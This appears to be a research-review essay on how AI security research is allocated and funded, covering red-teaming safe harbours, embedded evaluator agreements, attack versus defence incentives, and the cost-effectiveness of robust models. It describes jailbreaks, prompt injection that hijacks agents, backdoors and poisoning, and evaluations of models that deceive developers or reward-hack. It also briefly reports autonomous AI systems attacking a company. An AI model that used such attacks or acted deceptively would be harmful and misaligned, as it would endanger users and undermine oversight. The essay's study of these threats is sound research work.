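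### Cheap and expensive subjects

A basic phishing study needs some emails and volunteers. An attack on an image classifier needs a public dataset such as CIFAR-10 and modest computing power. Many jailbreaks require only a chatbot account, which may help explain why so many papers cover them. By contrast, measuring the effect of a backdoor in a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes another difficulty with testing deployed models. Researchers prefer to test systems with millions of users, because a weakness there matters immediately. But rigorous work often requires things that companies rarely provide, such as the model's score for each possible next word, a copy of the model from before safety training, and a version that won't change during the study.

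Cost explains only part of the pattern. Experiments on small tables of data cost about as much as experiments on small pictures, yet researchers have published far fewer papers on attacks against models that use tables. This may be because an attacker can change almost any pixel, while the entries in a bank record have to remain consistent with one another. Researchers have also published dozens of papers on copying a model from a chip's physical signals, even though this requires measuring equipment.

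### Terms of use and safe harbours

In 2024, leading AI companies' terms of use prohibited independent tests for most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. A researcher who loses an account may also lose access needed for other projects.

Longpre and colleagues say that fear of this might lead researchers to choose milder prompt attacks over dangerous ones, and text over images or tool use. That would help explain why there is so much more research on chatbots than on agents. However, their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and they were campaigning for better access. A survey asking researchers which projects they had abandoned, and why, would be stronger evidence.

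They proposed that companies offer two kinds of protection. A *legal safe harbour* would protect good-faith research from legal action if it followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A *technical safe harbour* would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts qualify, or it could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

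By late 2026, companies could adopt a ready-made version of the legal protection. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) describes a framework from HackerOne, a company that runs programmes in which outsiders report security flaws for rewards. Organisations that adopt the framework agree to three things:

- They will take no legal action over good-faith AI research.
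- They will grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service.
- They will support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

Adoption is voluntary, and the protection applies only to systems the organisation owns or controls. A shop could authorise tests of its own customer assistant, but a researcher might still need permission from the company whose model the assistant runs on.

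Legislators have done less. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the Disclose.io blog, examined ten US state bills on the most advanced AI and found that none includes a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. A Michigan bill, for instance, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A developer that responded by blocking suspicious requests might also block someone using a model to test a company's defences with the company's permission.

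### Agreements with outside evaluators

The biggest change in access came in October and November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

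The table's details of Anthropic's arrangements come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI's terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which the blogger thezvi quotes them at length.

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with company hardware and office space; no access to customer data or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
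| Anthropic: SecureBio | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic: Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | At an early stage, with more limited access than METR |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm information from staff unless Apollo can establish it independently |
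| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Access to selected versions of the model and records of its behaviour |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

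Most of this work is about what models do without an attacker's influence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Only one of the seven arrangements, Faculty's, explicitly includes adversarial testing. The arrangements may therefore improve knowledge of misalignment much more than knowledge of poisoning, extraction or prompt injection.

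OpenAI's agreements also give less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

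Such restrictions affect coverage because evaluators who answer questions agreed in advance are less likely to find weaknesses nobody thought to ask about. Limited time also affects coverage. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had only six days on site to investigate an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results often lacked key details or were wrong.

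Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to criticise it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise an assessor's access to future models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a legal safe harbour into each agreement, so that evaluators don't narrow their tests or soften their conclusions out of fear of liability. This would help with legal threats, but a company could still decline to renew the agreement.

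The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but signing is voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists Meta and Chinese AI companies among those that had not signed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

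The agreements do little for anyone outside them, such as a university researcher who wants to test a proprietary model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that evaluation is concentrated in well-resourced places and that researchers from the Global South are consistently underrepresented.

Restrictions on access to proprietary models are well documented, but their influence on what researchers choose to study is not. One way to investigate it is to compare research on those models with research on open models, whose weights anyone can download. If researchers neglect an attack on proprietary models but study it thoroughly on open ones, access is probably the obstacle. If they neglect it on both, they must have another reason.

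### Rewards for attacks and defences

Zhang has data showing that reviews cite more attack papers than defence papers. The explanations for this are mostly argument, supported by examples and remarks from other papers, and Zhang calls several of them only likely.

The firmest part concerns what each kind of paper has to prove. Suppose Δ is again the set of permitted changes to an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*. An attack paper makes a claim of the form

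there is some *δ* in Δ for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*

and a defence paper ideally makes the opposite claim:

for every *δ* in Δ, *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*

One successful example proves that an attack can work, but no number of failed attacks proves that a defence does. This difference is a matter of logic and would remain even if reviewers favoured both equally. A defence must also leave the model useful, and it can interfere with other defences. Zhang cites work by Duddu and colleagues on such conflicts, in which making a model more robust may weaken its privacy.

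Novelty is also easier to achieve with an attack. Every new model or product is a new target, and a researcher can publish a paper showing that a known method works on it. Meeus and colleagues observed that papers on membership inference surged after the GPT models were released, and that many had weak evaluations. This supports Zhang's point, but it covers only one type of attack.

Zhang also thinks that attacks bring more lasting prestige. A later attack can make a defence worthless, while the discovery of a weakness may remain instructive after the weakness is fixed. Zhang does not measure prestige, but a first step would be to compare how often other papers cite attack and defence papers five years after publication.

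Attacks can also be cheaper to study than defences. Horváth and colleagues show that researchers can copy a model from a chip's physical signals with fairly accessible laboratory equipment, but preventing this may require redesigned hardware. Du and colleagues describe less demanding protection against gradient inversion in federated learning, such as having participants send less precise updates, but this needs careful tuning for each system so that the model still learns well. University researchers can demonstrate such weaknesses more easily than they can maintain a protected product.

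Finally, some defences may be missing from the literature. Nayan and colleagues, who reviewed the extraction of models from phones and other devices, knew of no industry defences against several of the threats. Companies may have none, but if they are keeping them secret, counts of papers make defence look further behind than it is.

These reasons are incomplete. Defences are equally hard to prove at every conference, but ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI all have more defence papers than attack papers in Zhang's count. Differences between communities must therefore matter too. Comparing acceptance rates for attack and defence papers would test this directly. Anyone could do this for at least one major conference, ICLR, because it publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected submissions.

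Zhang considers the objection that researchers have to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field should have more attacks than defenses. Zhang replies that the gap should then have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened. This reply is not decisive, because new kinds of model kept appearing during those years, and researchers may have needed time to learn how each kind fails.

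Programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws also reward attacks, but not always the ones academics study. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme that pays for ways to hijack an agent with text, if they work at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. GitLab (2026) doesn't pay for prompt injection on its own, but may if it leads to further harm. Jailbreaks are by far the most common attack in Iyer and colleagues' papers, so public rewards of this kind probably don't drive that literature.

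### Funding

The largest recent commitment is for evaluation rather than open research. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least 1 billion US dollars over five years in capacity to evaluate advanced AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least 400 million dollars a year. The work includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing alignment, but Anthropic doesn't give a separate amount for each. Anthropic also acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system.

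The 2026 project that classified papers from three machine learning conferences has some data on philanthropic funding. Of roughly 2,300 papers on AI safety, 120 credit the foundation Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. Only about 600 have a confirmed link to any of the safety organisations, programmes or funders on the project's list. That share has fallen as the field has grown, from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026.

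Specialised safety funding therefore can't account for most of this research, even allowing for links that the project missed. Ordinary university and government grants might, but the project did not track all of them. It also did not report funding by subject, so we can't tell from its figures whether funding leads researchers to study evasion rather than extraction. To find out, someone would have to sort grants by type of attack and check whether papers on the same attack increased a year or two later.

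### Does attention follow perceived harm?

Researchers may study the attacks they believe do the most damage. Phishing fits this explanation well, since it is common and the experts Mirsky and colleagues surveyed considered it a leading threat.

Security testers have also turned to AI as companies have deployed more of it. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague reports that the number of HackerOne programmes with AI systems doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 222%. If both figures cover the same period, reports per programme rose by about 60%. This suggests that testers' attention follows deployment, and perhaps expected harm. But a company that adds an AI system to its programme also gives testers permission to test it and offers them money, so access and rewards improved at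 the same time.

The amount of research on evasion is harder to explain this way. Thousands of papers are about tiny changes to images, but few recorded attacks have used such changes. Researchers may still have expected great harm, for example from self-driving cars that misread road signs, so the small number of recorded attacks doesn't rule the explanation out.

To separate perceived harm from the other causes, researchers need events that change one and leave the rest alone. Anthropic's accusation that Chinese laboratories had copied Claude on a large scale is a good candidate. It probably made model extraction look more harmful, but it made experiments no cheaper and publication no easier. Someone could compare the number of extraction papers per month before and after the accusation with the number on membership inference, which it did not concern:

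effect = (extraction after − extraction before) − (membership inference after − membership inference before)

As an invented example, if extraction papers rose from 10 to 25 a month and membership inference papers rose from 8 to 12, the effect would be 15 − 4 = 11 papers a month. This assumes that both subjects would otherwise have grown by the same amount, and the comparison has to allow several months for writing the papers. The release of a powerful open model would allow the reverse test, because it makes many attacks easier to study without making them more harmful.

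A survey in which researchers rate each type of attack for harm, cost, access and ease of publication could also help, by showing which rating best predicts what they work on. People who have spent years on one attack may come to see it as especially dangerous, so the survey should start with doctoral students who have not yet chosen a subject.

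## Should more research go to making models resilient?

Patria and colleagues' count doesn't show that research on the resilience of models is scarce, but there may be good reasons to do more of it anyway. The case for more research rests on four premises:

1. Models now make important decisions and act as agents.
2. Attackers have reason to target them.
3. Present knowledge is not enough to secure them.
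4. More research would help.

These premises apply much more strongly to some models than to others. An email agent that reads messages from strangers needs more protection than a model that forecasts a warehouse's stock from the company's own records.

### Which models can outsiders reach?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that people can now easily get agents that control a web browser or a whole computer, often with broad access to private files or email. An attacker who hijacks such an agent gains the same access. Agents are also often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models running as chatbots.

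Many other models are hard for an outsider to attack. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how much access outsiders have to their systems. The table shows how many reported that outsiders have the access each attack requires.

| Attack | What the outsider needs | Share of participants |
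|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | To submit inputs and see the answers | 37.3% |
| Model extraction | To submit inputs and see the answers | 35.3% |
| Evasion without access to the model's inner workings | To submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Backdoor | To alter training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | To submit inputs and see the model itself | 4.1% |

A quarter of the participants gave outsiders no access to the data, the inputs, the model or its outputs. But the figures for backdoors may be too low, because 48.1% of participants further trained models from third parties. An attacker could put a backdoor in one of those models without access to the participant's data.

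The survey also provides little evidence about agents, because it dates from mid-2023 and the researchers didn't recruit people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. An agent can be exposed to prompt injection even if its owner lets nobody else use it. The objection that attackers can't reach most models therefore limits the case for more research to the systems they can reach, but the number of those systems is growing.

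### Do real attackers need sophisticated methods?

Attackers with reason to target a model may still have no use for the methods that researchers study. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

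Data from a security company's phishing detector supported the same conclusion. Most of the web pages that the detector could not classify with confidence were simply unlike anything in its training data, and the few others that Apruzzese and colleagues examined used tricks known for decades.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection. An attacker normally can't see the detector's gradients or send it test queries, and changing one feature of network traffic often forces changes in others. Most defences against gradient-based attacks therefore take a lot of resources for the protection they give.

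However, a simple trick that fools a detector is still an attack on a model. These findings are a reason to study simple attacks more and elaborate ones less, but they don't show that models are safe. Successful evasion also often goes unnoticed, so its absence from an incident database is weak evidence that it is rare. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove real attackers don't use gradients.

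*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers could get similar results without gradients by making random changes to a file, keeping the best one and repeating. If so, a gradient-based test can still help estimate what a patient attacker might achieve, but the paper assumes the results would be similar and doesn't demonstrate it.

Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey compared the number of queries that attacks need in research with the number allowed in practice. In most of the studies they compared on evasion without access to the model, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of survey participants set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit. An attack that needs 500 queries also fits within any higher limit, and about 24% of participants allowed at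 least 1,000 queries or set no limit, so the mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% figure suggests.

The mismatch is more serious for poisoning. Most of the poisoning studies that Grosse and colleagues compared altered 10% to 30% of the training data, while participants tended to take either a large share of their data from public sources or none. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks they examined are possible in practice and need countermeasures. They recommend studying attackers who can make fewer than 100 queries or alter less than 10% of the data.

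### Are the known defences good enough?

Better use of existing defences might do more good than inventing new ones. According to Casper and Mindermann, established methods such as monitoring and red-teaming could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents. They write that better methods won't be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them.

Organisations have been slow to act for years. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) noted that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, yet almost 90% of organisations in a survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. More papers would not have helped an organisation without staff to apply the existing ones.

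Zhang acknowledges the objection that a defence may go unused because it slows a product down, makes it less accurate or requires new hardware. In that case the useful work is engineering and maintenance, which barely shows up in counts of papers. But Zhang argues that defences which exist only as private engineering practices don't give other researchers a shared understanding of what works, so difficulties with deployment are another reason to reward public research on defence.

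This reply shows that public knowledge is valuable, but not that the next defence paper would be more useful than installing a defence that already exists. That depends on the attack. Companies can apply known methods to many ordinary failures, but they have no reliable defence against jailbreaks, so better use of present knowledge won't be enough there. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in use.

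### Has earlier research made models safer?

Researchers have published thousands of papers on evasion, but many of the defences they proposed failed when tested properly. It is therefore reasonable to ask why more papers would produce better defences.

One reply is that a defence can be useful even if attackers can still get past it. Casper and Mindermann report that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to circumvent their safeguards, although both human experts and automated attacks still succeed. Effort matters because most attackers want a profit. An attack is worthwhile only if

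chance of success × gain > cost

Suppose an attack brings in 500 dollars when it works, and it works half the time, so each attempt brings in 250 dollars on average. If a defence raises the cost of an attempt from 10 to 1,000 dollars, an attacker motivated by money will stop. But a researcher who still breaks the defence half the time would report the same success rate as before.

Making attacks more expensive won't stop every attacker. A state that wants a particular secret may be willing to pay 1,000 dollars for it. And once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, other people can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

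Research papers also rarely contain the figures needed for this comparison. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Papers usually count queries instead, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of the subject, so the attack with fewer queries may well have taken more work.

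The past emphasis on attacks may also have made sense if the field was still learning how models fail. Zhang concedes that attack research can correct exaggerated fears, as Du and colleagues' review did by showing that some gradient inversion attacks are weaker than earlier papers suggested.

Zhang accepts that some subfields may still need mostly attack research, but doubts that this is true of adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction, which researchers have studied for years. In those areas, another attack paper may add less than a better defence. By the same reasoning, attack research on agents is probably still worthwhile, because researchers are only beginning to catalogue how agents fail.

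### Hardening the model or securing the system

Even if a model is easy to fool, its owner may have cheaper ways to prevent harm than making it robust. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies don't immediately need robust models. Robust training usually reduces accuracy, and it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

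They compare the expected cost of errors for the two kinds of model. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong no more often on attacks than on other inputs. The expected costs per input are:

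ordinary model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*

robust model: [*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*] × (1 − *A* + *z*)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two models perform equally well when *z* = *A* × *p*. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of less than one percentage point. Robust image classifiers in Bunzel's comparison lost 7.9 points on average, so a robust model with that loss would be a worse choice than the ordinary one in this example.

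The answer changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that approves loans. An honest customer who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same equations allow a loss of about 8.7 points, and the robust model becomes slightly cheaper. If attacks and ordinary errors cost the same, the robust model would become cheaper once attacks made up more than about 8.3% of inputs. That share is conceivable for a spam filter but not for most business software.

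These calculations favour the robust model because they leave out the cost of training it and assume it withstands attacks better than real robust models do. On the other hand, they treat the share of attacks as fixed. An attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again, so a company that bases its decision on last year's attack rate may underestimate the danger.

Security measures around the model can reduce the damage from attacks without making the model less accurate. To counter poisoning, Raff and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures, which let a company check that nobody has altered its training data since a trusted person approved it. Signatures wouldn't help if the data was already poisoned when that person approved it.

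Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which combines machine learning with other techniques in a series of layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as attempts to probe the system with many queries, and only a few events reach the deep learning model at the end. Spammers don't get an immediate answer, so they have trouble learning which change worked. If three layers each missed 20% of attacks independently, only 0.8% would get past all three. Real layers may share weaknesses, which would let more attacks through.

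Agents make this approach harder. An email assistant that can't send messages is safer but less useful, and one that asks for approval at every step saves its user little time. The more people want an agent to do on its own, the more they lose by restricting it, and the more useful a robust model becomes. Research on resilience should cover both the model and the protections around it, and work on better permissions, monitoring and recovery may be more useful than another attempt to harden the model.

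### Would robust models also prevent AI-enabled attacks?

A model that resists jailbreaks is harder to misuse for phishing or break-ins, so even people who care only about AI-enabled attacks have a reason to support research on robustness. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign jailbroke Claude although it could have downloaded an unrestricted model, presumably because Claude was better at the work. If the jailbreak had failed, the group would have had to use a weaker model or do more by hand.

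Robustness helps less when requests look innocent, as they did when the group split its attack into small tasks. An accountant and a fraudster might both ask a model to write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, and if it refused the fraudster, it would have to refuse the accountant too.

Freely downloadable models are a bigger problem for the argument. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones, depending on the task. Anyone who downloads one can switch off its filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Making a proprietary model more robust therefore delays a new kind of misuse by about 3 to 12 months, unless downloadable models also become harder to misuse.

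How much this delay helps depends on the attack. It hardly helps against ordinary phishing emails, since older models already write them well. It could help a lot when a new model is much better at finding software flaws, because defenders could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable one.

Some researchers are trying to make downloadable models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. According to Casper and Mindermann, the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models protected by methods applied after the main training. Methods that try to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge have been less successful, withstanding only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining.

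It is unclear which other abilities developers could remove by filtering training data. Instructions for growing a pathogen are fairly distinct from other text, but writing a phishing email requires only the ability to write a persuasive message, which developers couldn't remove without ruining the model for ordinary use. The argument that robustness limits AI-enabled attacks is therefore strongest for advanced break-ins with the newest proprietary models and weakest for phishing, the most common threat in Patria and colleagues' review.

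### More papers, more defence or more testing?

People who call for "more research" on resilience may have any of three proposals in mind, and each would lead to different work.

The first is to publish more papers about attacks on models, which would correct the imbalance in Patria and colleagues' table but might not protect anyone. A hundred papers on altering photographs of cats would raise the count as much as a hundred papers on hijacked email agents.

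Zhang proposes rewarding defence research better. Reviewers could do this by accepting a defence that works under clearly stated limits instead of expecting it to stop every attack. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, who are the most common kind. Zhang's proposal also covers secure hardware, benchmark maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they learn, but Zhang doesn't specify which incentives would bring any of this about.

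The remaining proposal is to test more of the models that people already use. Much of this requires no new method. Few of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index came with published safety results, and developers could run known attacks on their agents and publish the results. Such work might never appear in a journal, so it could make products safer without changing any count of papers. Testing wouldn't fix the weaknesses it found, and fixing jailbreaks and prompt injection might require a better defence than anyone has yet built.

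### What two international reports recommend

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes. It calls for faster growth in public and private investment in AI safety research. Several of its priorities concern the resilience of models:

| Problem | Research that the Singapore Consensus recommends |
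|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and similar attacks | Train models against more, and more varied, attacks; develop better training methods |
| Prompt injection and hijacked agents | Build defences, monitor agents as they run, and confine them so that mistakes stay contained |
| Misuse of downloadable models | Filter training data, develop more durable ways to remove dangerous knowledge, and test models after hostile retraining |
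| Weaknesses that tests miss | Improve automated attacks and test several agents together |
| Attacks that succeed anyway | Share incident reports and repair software flaws faster |

The last row belongs to "societal resilience", which the 2026 edition treats as a separate area of research because prevention has not been enough. The emphasis on recovery fits the evidence on agents. Researchers have proposed hundreds of safeguards for them but few ways to repair a compromised system.

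The consensus is good evidence that many specialists consider these problems important. It doesn't settle how much money each problem should get, and some contributors work in fields that would benefit from more funding. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it offers little guidance on malware scanners or models that analyze medical images.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Those that act too early may commit to measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Research on resilience can ease this dilemma if it shows early which measures work. The report is sometimes mentioned alongside the consensus, but it makes no specific policy recommendations and doesn't say how to divide a research budget.

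### Where should the next grant go?

A funder choosing the next project needs to know what it would achieve, and the share of papers already published on a subject is a poor guide. A subject may have few papers because researchers overlooked it, but also because the attacks it covers do little harm, the problem is too hard, or nobody would use the solution.

A rough estimate of a project's expected benefit is

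chance that it works × chance that someone uses the result × harm prevented if they do

The following example uses invented numbers for three projects that cost the same.

| Project | Earlier papers | Chance that it works | Chance of use | Harm prevented | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a well-studied defence | 5,000 | 5% | 40% | $50 million | $1.0 million |
| Build the first defence against a rare attack | 10 | 20% | 10% | $20 million | $0.4 million |
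| Test a product and install known defences | Not a research topic | 80% | 75% | $5 million | $3.0 million |

The rare attack has only 10 papers, and a project on it is four times as likely to work as one on the well-studied defence, which is the advantage people expect from a neglected subject. The project still has the lowest expected benefit, because few people would use the result and the attack does less harm. If the attack could do 60 million dollars of harm, the project's expected benefit would rise to 1.2 million dollars, more than that of the work on the well-studied defence. Neglect can therefore be a good reason to look more closely at a subject, but the funder also has to consider how much harm the attack could do and how many people would use the result.

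The example leaves out that a method published by researchers can protect many products, including some that don't exist yet, while installing a defence protects only one. A funder should count the harm those later uses would prevent, although they are hard to predict. Companies have their own reasons to protect their products, so public money may achieve more on work that no single company would pay for, such as shared tests or defences for downloadable models.

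Nobody has reliable values for most of these numbers. Funders could start collecting them by checking, three years after each grant, whether anyone has used the resulting defence and whether it has withstood attacks designed to defeat it.
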